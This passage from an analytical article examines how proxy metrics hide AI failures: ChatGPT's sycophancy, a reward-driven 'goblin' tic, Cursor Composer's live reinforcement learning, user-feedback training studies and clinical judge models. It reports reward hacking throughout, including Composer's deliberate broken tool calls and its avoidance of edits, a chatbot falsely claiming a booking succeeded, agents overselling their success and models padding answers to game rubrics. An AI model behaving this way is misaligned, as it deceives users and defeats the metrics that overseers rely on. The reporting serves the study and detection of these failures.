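In that experiment, satisfaction and the wish to return rose as the effect on people's behaviour got worse. Asking users again a month later might help when bad advice has an obvious result, such as a failed café. It would help less when someone has lost a friend and still believes the friend was to blame. To detect that kind of harm, a company would need to measure what happened to the friendship or ask somebody other than the user.

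Rare, severe effects are even harder to see in an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Even if all of them stopped clicking thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

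OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for such conversations. Only later did they start looking for signs of suicide and self-harm. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a good reason not to treat rising use as proof of quality.

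### Flattery in newer models

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

OpenAI's own figures, reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, show that the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In the company's early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

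Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, which put OpenAI back under pressure to please users.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that measures both flattery and coldness. A language model plays a user who sends five messages and pushes for a preferred answer, and a judge model grades the whole conversation. The judge checks for unjustified agreement or praise, and separately for replies that ignore or distort what the user shared or override the user's decisions. With a standard prompt, the share of conversations with a sycophancy failure ranged from 26.2%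 for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's 14.5%, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones in which another model had failed.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first and another they had tuned by hand to do well on both measures.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices |
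|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tuned for both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tuned for both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A team that measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy prompt and upset users who had shared something painful. The tuned prompt's results probably overstate how well it works, since the researchers wrote it with their own grading rules in mind. They warn against using their judge as a training reward, because that would teach a model to satisfy the judge's interpretation of those rules.

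About 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of only that reply would miss most of them. A test without the user's history can miss more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user raised its excessive agreement by 45%. OpenAI had seen memory sometimes make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

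The user's mood also affects sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) tested seven models on the same actions and opinions, presented either as the user's own or as someone else's. The models softened or withheld criticism when the actions or opinions were the user's own, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. They often became noncommittal instead of agreeing outright, which a test that counts only agreement would miss.

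*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of eleven findings about sycophancy and deception, six had largely disappeared in newer models. For example, models now seldom abandon a correct answer just because someone challenges it. But their tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers was stronger than in the original study. In *FIGS*, giving way to pressure was still the most common failure, perhaps because its simulated users argue about matters of judgement over several messages. A single sycophancy score could therefore fall or rise depending on which of these behaviours it includes.

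### A trendline for one word

The word "goblin" is much easier to count than flattery. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words typically appeared in metaphors such as "little goblin", which were harmless in any one answer, and the company wasn't especially alarmed. Their use jumped again with GPT-5.4, which prompted a second investigation.

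A word count, like a count of Codex's mid-sentence language switches, can detect a change far too small to notice in an average quality score. OpenAI gives no base rate, but suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned goblins before GPT-5.1. In a million answers from each version, a 175% rise would take the count from 100 to 275. The standard error of the difference is √(100 + 275), or about 19, so the rise is about nine standard errors. If each of the 175 extra answers scored 10 points lower on a 100-point scale because of the goblins, the average score would fall by less than 0.002 points.

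The second investigation traced most of the mentions to a small segment of the traffic. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one choice, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing a segment's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its mention rate relative to the average:

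Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average

All other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average

Nerdy's mention rate was about 78 times that of other traffic (26.7 / 0.34). If people had simply started talking about goblins more, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The change over time was just as uneven. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin use fell by 3.2% with the default personality and rose by 3,881.4% with Nerdy, to about 40 times its earlier level. Suppose that Nerdy's 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions describe GPT-5.4's traffic, that Nerdy was equally popular before, and that the remaining personalities changed as the default did. Nerdy's mention rate under GPT-5.2 would then have been only about twice that of other traffic. ChatGPT's total goblin mentions would have nearly tripled, with the whole increase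 coming from Nerdy.

### Finding the reward

The Nerdy instructions explain why that personality was whimsical, but they don't readily explain a fortyfold rise between versions. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex to compare the model's answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

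Comparing answers to the same task is sensible because it prevents differences between tasks from distorting the result. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 75 tries. The audit is weaker evidence that the words themselves earned the reward, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout. OpenAI could have isolated the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions.

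The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the style had spread from Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.2% fall in the default personality's use of the word. The questions in the training samples may have differed in kind from those in real traffic, or later training may have suppressed the habit in the default personality. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread, because it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

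Goblin metaphors can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because OpenAI takes some of those examples from model outputs. If the reward favours answers with goblins, more of them appear in the model's output and then in the next set of examples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions goblins, and those answers are three times as likely as others to become training examples. If each new model copies its examples exactly, the number of goblin answers per 1,000 will rise to about 3, 9, 26 and 75 over four rounds. The word can therefore persist even if later training rewards it less strongly. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

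### What a lower count proves

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the shares above, moving all Nerdy users to other personalities would cut mentions by about two-thirds without changing the model's weights. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data.

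These remedies came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI then instructed the model to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. But OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction and "let the creatures run free", so it evidently expected the habit to return without it. A count of creature mentions taken with the instruction in place would measure how well the model obeyed it rather than the strength of the underlying habit.

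Filtering the training data goes deeper, but it also targets only the words that OpenAI listed. A model that has learned to add unwanted whimsy could switch to wizards or other fanciful images, and the goblin count would still fall to zero. *FIGS* cites work showing that carefully filtered data can still produce sycophantic models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 training examples that a tracing method had linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect, although the same approach worked well against other behaviours. A verbal tic may be easier to remove than a general tendency to agree, but OpenAI would still need to check for more than the listed words.

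People discovered both of ChatGPT's problems by noticing something odd. The researcher who asked for the goblin count had already seen a few goblins, and the testers who disliked HH had no sycophancy score to support them. A company could search more widely by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing how often each uses every word. With 50,000 words, the usual 5% test would flag about 2,500 by chance. Dividing the 5% among all the words raises the threshold to about 4.9 standard errors. In the earlier example, with 100,000 answers from each version, the rise in goblins would be only 2.9 standard errors. That is enough for someone already watching that word but too little for the wider search, for which a million answers would be plenty.

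Someone would still have to decide which flagged words mattered. Flattery is harder to find this way because it has no fixed vocabulary. A count of "brilliant" and "great question" might have risen with HH, but ChatGPT could stop using those words and still encourage someone to open the soggy cereal café.

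## Cursor's Composer: training on live user reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer, can release several updates to the model in a day, each trained on how programmers reacted to the previous version. OpenAI made major updates to GPT-4o only every few months. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to customers who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The editor records what they do with the answers, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward. Cursor tests the new version for regressions, releases it if the tests show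 no significant decline, and repeats the cycle.

The cycle is short because this kind of training works best on data from the model version being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The regression tests include CursorBench. Cursor takes the benchmark's tasks from its own coding sessions and refreshes them every few months (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). But frequent releases can hide a slow decline. If Cursor compared each version only with the last, it would probably miss a loss of 0.1 points, and a hundred such losses in three weeks would add up to 10 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

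### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and response latency by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If the rise was relative and users had kept 60% of edits before, they would now keep 61.4%. Detecting that rise would take about 20,000 edits from each version, by the formula used earlier for Claude's serving faults. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so the larger question is how well the three metrics measure the quality of the code.

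Latency doesn't directly measure output quality. A model can respond faster because it works more efficiently or because it does less work, as Claude Code did after Anthropic lowered its default effort.

Dissatisfied replies are a more direct measure of quality. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor uses a language model to read what users write after the agent's first output. A user who moves on to the next feature probably got what they wanted, while one who pastes in an error message didn't. This method catches only problems that users notice and mention, so it misses users who give up and close the editor without replying.

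Edit retention is the most direct of the three signals. Cursor also tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A programmer who deletes the agent's code has usually found something wrong with it, but people also keep code they haven't read.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had recorded and agreed to share, and used an automatic scanner to count the security vulnerabilities each change introduced.

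| Who wrote the code in the session | Share of the agent's code that users committed | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| People and the agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions with the most vulnerabilities. Baumann and colleagues say the higher retention could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The groups may also have worked on different kinds of projects, so the table doesn't prove that careless acceptance caused the vulnerabilities. But a team judging quality by retention alone would have rated the riskier code higher.

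Tracking code for months brings other problems. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that, at any given time, developers were about 17% less likely to modify an agent's lines than a person's, among lines not yet modified, if each accepted set of changes counted equally. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) showed how much such results depend on the method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses of Devin, an agent that works without supervision, found that developers modified its code sooner than human code. Only 3 of the 22 found this after the paper allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Even a reliable survival figure would be hard to interpret, because developers often rewrite good code in a busy project and leave bad code alone in an abandoned one.

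Jain says Cursor looks for consistent movement across several live metrics instead of optimising one. This makes it harder for a quirk in one metric to mislead the company. It doesn't help detect a security hole users haven't noticed, because they will keep the code and won't complain.

### Broken tool calls

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes the model writes a call that the software can't execute. Cursor originally dropped these attempts from the training data, so they could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

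Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a dropped attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for a real attempt is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one-half. At a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so breaking the call gives a higher reward. At 70%, the average rises to +0.4 and a real attempt is the better option. Broken calls become more common on hard tasks even if the model doesn't plan it, because training makes failed attempts less likely but never discourages broken calls.

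Cursor had used the same arithmetic deliberately in Tab, its autocomplete tool. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. Showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, where p is now the chance of acceptance. Tab therefore earns more by showing nothing when that chance is below 25%.

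The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Users lose little when an autocomplete tool makes no suggestion, but a broken tool call can leave them without the work they asked for.

Dropping the broken calls can also make a quality trendline rise as the product gets worse. Suppose 60 of every 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 40 are hard, with a 20% chance. If the model attempts them all, it completes 54 easy tasks and 8 hard ones, a success rate of 62%. If it makes a broken call on every hard task, the pipeline drops those 40 and records 54 successes in 60 attempts, or 90%. The measured success rate rises 28 points even though users get eight fewer finished tasks.

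Plotting the share of missing attempts next to the score would expose this. With 40 of 100 results missing, the true success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, so the team couldn't claim an improvement on 62%. Baumann and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own recorded sessions, which had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If users had abandoned 20% of all sessions without leaving a record, and those sessions deserved a zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

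Cursor fixed the exploit by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would earn −1, so a real attempt with any chance of success would score higher on average. But calls can also fail because an outside service is down, so the penalty should apply only to the model's own mistakes. Heule and Katz say that Cursor's error monitoring distinguishes between these causes.

Developers face the same choice with attempts that run past the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaving these attempts out of training made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor kept them in, but said it did so because leaving them out had shown no benefit in small trials.

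### Clarifying questions and the editing rate

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This exploit was subtler because clarifying questions are often useful. Cursor wants Composer to ask them when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

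Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk. With the simple rewards above, questions would replace only edits with less than a 50% chance of success, and the editing rate would then level off. The rate could keep falling if the reward for each edit were measured against the average edit, ignoring questions. Suppose four equally common kinds of edit succeed 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. The average is 60%, so training discourages the 50% and 30% kinds. Once questions have replaced those, the average rises to 80%, and training starts to discourage the 70% kind too.

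A better reward would take the user's time into account. If the answer to a question raises the chance of a correct edit from 50% to 90%, the question is probably worth asking. If the request was already clear and the chance stays at 50%, the question only delays the work.

The editing rate added information that a score for the quality of edits couldn't provide:

successful edits per 100 requests = 100 × share of responses with edits × share of those edits that succeed

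If 80% of responses contain edits and 70% of those succeed, users get 56 successful edits per 100 requests. Suppose the model then replaces the riskier edits with questions, until only 40% of responses contain an edit and 90% of those succeed. The quality score rises by 20 points, but users now get only 36 successful edits per 100 requests.

The editing rate could reveal the problem because it was not part of the reward. Training did not push Composer to keep the rate high, so it fell when Composer began avoiding edits. If Cursor had also rewarded a high editing rate, Composer could have made a trivial edit, such as adding a comment, with each question it asked. The editing rate would then have looked normal while the model still avoided the work.

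The fix may therefore have made the editing rate less useful as a guard metric. If the new reward directly favors edits, Composer may make unnecessary ones. The technical report describes a separate test for this, in which the user asks a question and the model should leave the code unchanged.

The editing rate also has no obviously correct level. It can fall because more users are asking for explanations, which was the most common specific type of request in *SWE-chat*. Comparing two versions on the same traffic would rule out that cause. A team could also track clarifying questions directly. Claude Code asked them in about 3% of turns in *SWE-chat*, so a large rise should be easy to spot.

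### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it could take advantage of any stage of data collection. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score, because real users have work to finish and will object. They say each attempted exploit therefore becomes a kind of bug report, and that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must lead to a better model.

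Live training removes the exploits that depend on an artificial environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company found new kinds of reward hacking as it scaled up the artificial tasks used to train Composer 2.5. In some of those tasks, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and was rewarded based on automatic tests.

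However, both of Composer's exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. People who got broken calls were probably annoyed, but the pipeline discarded those cases. Cursor credits its monitoring, rather than user complaints, with catching the second exploit. Monitoring also works in simulated training, where Cursor noticed Composer 2 writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits.

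Users also can't object to faults they haven't noticed. Composer usually receives their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough to discover that a program crashes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

Suppose a careful coding style produces 10 crashes and 1 security hole per 100 edits, while a hasty style produces 8 crashes and 5 holes. If users notice 90% of crashes and 5% of holes within the hour, they will object to about 9 faults in the careful code and 7.5 in the hasty code. A reward based on their reactions would favour the hasty style, even though that style produces more faults in total and five times as many security holes.

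Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished result. That should help with faults that show up when someone tries the program. For hidden faults, Cursor could run a security scanner on the edits users keep and plot the results over time. It would need to leave those results out of the reward, or the model might learn to write insecure code that the scanner doesn't detect.

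### Experiments on training from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on how such training can go wrong. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

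Coding agents also sometimes report success they haven't achieved. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. This doesn't show that training on user feedback caused the overselling.

In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Williams and colleagues made 2% of the simulated users gullible and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to do so with those users while treating the others properly. Even if every reply to the gullible users became harmful, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

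The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of making one. Dropping a bad example from the training data doesn't penalise it, as Cursor also found. But when the researchers used the removed conversations as negative examples, the results weren't consistently better.

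Simulated users may not react as people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with people, the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforced each other. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from the start, and the models became less sycophantic in response. An experiment with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate how far a behaviour would develop with real users.

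Meta tested similar training on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. The predictor looked like an excellent proxy because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in the reaction rate across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly trained for these reactions.

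Meta then used the predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on the predictor asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. About one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so a 28% increase means 280 more hearts per million responses. The same million would contain about 20,800 more responses with "bye".

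This is evidence against relying on users to expose cheating, because their reactions, as measured by the metric, kept improving. Meta found the problem by reading responses and counting a word that was not part of the reward. Programmers have more reason than casual chatbot users to check what they receive, so Cursor's signal is probably better than a heart reaction, but it still depends on what programmers check.

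Tencent has tried learning from the code that users finally write instead of from their approval. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the text before and after the cursor when Tencent's autocomplete tool makes a suggestion. Once the programmer has finished there, the system trains the model to produce the code that now lies between those two passages. A deliberately bad suggestion would give no advantage in training, because the model would still be trained on the programmer's final version.

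The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but another model had first trimmed the training examples so that a user could check each one in seconds. Short suggestions are easier to accept, so some of the increase may have come from the shorter length. The method also assumes that the programmer's final code is correct. If that code contains a security hole the programmer missed, the model will learn to reproduce it.

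## Clinical AI tuned on a judge's scores

Cursor's reward comes from programmers, who at least run the code. Doctors are less likely to notice what is missing from a medical note drafted by an AI scribe, which listens to the consultation. One vendor's scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Clinicians can't check every note against the conversation, so developers use judge models to score the notes, and some use the scores to change the scribe.

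*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) follows one mistake through this process. A doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns, and the scribe leaves the instruction out of the note. The judge's marking guide has no item on follow-up instructions, so the note passes. The team then compares several prompts for the scribe and keeps the one with the best scores. If that prompt tends to drop such instructions, more notes will lack them, and the scores won't reflect the omissions.

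### Three uses of a judge

People can use a judge's scores just for information, such as to benchmark a scribe or to add a score to a note that a clinician is already reading. The clinician then decides what, if anything, needs fixing.

A judge's scores can also be used for selection, such as blocking a note, choosing which prompt goes live, or sorting the notes a clinician reads. Sorting counts as selection even if clinicians make every correction themselves, because they may never reach the notes at the bottom of the queue.

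Finally, a judge can supply the labels or rewards that train the scribe.

A judge whose scores only inform the team has to measure what it claims to measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that once the team uses those scores to select or train a scribe, it must also test the changed scribe by some means independent of the judge. Teams can easily miss this step, since anyone who compares two versions by their scores and keeps the higher-scoring one is already selecting.

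### How agreement hides missed failures

Developers often validate a judge by its rate of agreement with clinicians. For safety, the more important measure is sensitivity, the share of unsafe notes that the judge marks as failing.

Suppose a judge and a group of clinicians each check 100 notes for the emergency instruction. They disagree on ten. The judge passed five unsafe notes and failed five safe ones.

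| | 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe | 5 of the 100 notes are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe notes missed | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly failed | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement has the same weakness that accuracy had for the VA's score. If five of 100 notes were unsafe, a judge that passed every note would reach 95% agreement, and so would a judge that caught all five but wrongly failed five safe ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it distinguishes the two judges.

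Five unsafe notes are also too few to show that a judge is good. A judge that catches 70% of unsafe notes would catch all five about one time in six. A team can add more unsafe notes to the test, but it should report the results on them separately, because the sample no longer resembles ordinary work.

This happens with real judges too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the researchers asked for a pass or fail instead, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

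### Judges that miss what is missing

Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of AI scribes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges can find omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the rest.

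The researchers tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs varied in whether the judge checked for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When the flawed note had added or altered facts, the judges rated it below the unflawed version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it had missing facts, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

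In real use, a judge has no complete version of the same note to compare with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one. Two designs that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of those without.

Such a judge gives a team almost no reason to reject a prompt that leaves things out. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of notes with an omission from 10% to 20%. With the scoring design, the share of flagged notes would rise by only:

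0.10 × (8.3% − 6.5%) = 0.18 percentage points

A slightly smoother writing style could easily make up for that.

Judges probably catch altered facts more easily than missing ones because an altered fact leaves words they can compare with the transcript. Adding "is anything missing?" to the marking guide therefore doesn't help much. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt with more room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox and colleagues chose both rules for flagging notes after seeing the data, so results on new notes may be somewhat worse. Neither method worked when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

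The near-chance results also depend on the model. In one of two designs, a Gemini judge caught about 20% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of sound ones. It still found added and altered facts far more easily.

### What a checklist teaches

Training on a judge's scores often uses a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is:

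reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how adding up the weights can go wrong. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earned 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident earned 8, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earned 7. An answer that left out the warning signs but met the two easy criteria would earn 15 points and miss 10.

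The study trained a small Qwen model this way on medical questions. It then scored the model on coverage, with rubrics like those used in training, and on appropriateness, with physicians' criteria kept out of training.

| | Untrained | Trained on added weights | Trained on grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Average length, in characters | 3,000 | 11,700 | 9,800 |

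In one emergency, the model trained on added weights wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from getting that care.

Long answers were only part of the problem. A tighter length limit during training shortened answers by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any team could run this check before training.

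In the last column of the table, the judge gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. In the car-accident case, the group on recognising an emergency was worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that missed one item in it lost a quarter of the reward. This scoring recovered some of the lost appropriateness, but the groups' weights were still added together, and padding still raised the reward. The untrained model's short answers left out much of what the rubrics covered, so it wasn't better in every respect. For writing tasks, ordinary rubric training raised appropriateness by 16 points, so the damage depends on the task and its rubric.

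Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained another Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, using a judge that agreed closely with stronger models. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

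The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

The problem was worse with a weaker judge. In a run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% of those it newly credited by the end. Across all the runs, about a third of such mistakes came from crediting the answer for something it never said, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". A scribe's omissions go unnoticed in much the same way, but here the omission is also rewarded.

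Another benchmark of the same kind is a poor safeguard. When the model was trained with the strong judge, its score on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, kept rising until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain.

Better rewards can help. When *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewarded precision as well as coverage, the trained model's win rate on medical prompts, judged without a rubric, rose from 10.6% to 68.0%. But AI judges decided those comparisons and the main results of the other rubric studies, and related judges can miss the same errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured an 8-point fall in appropriateness instead of 28. None of these studies measured harm to patients.

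### A prompt that made answers look safer

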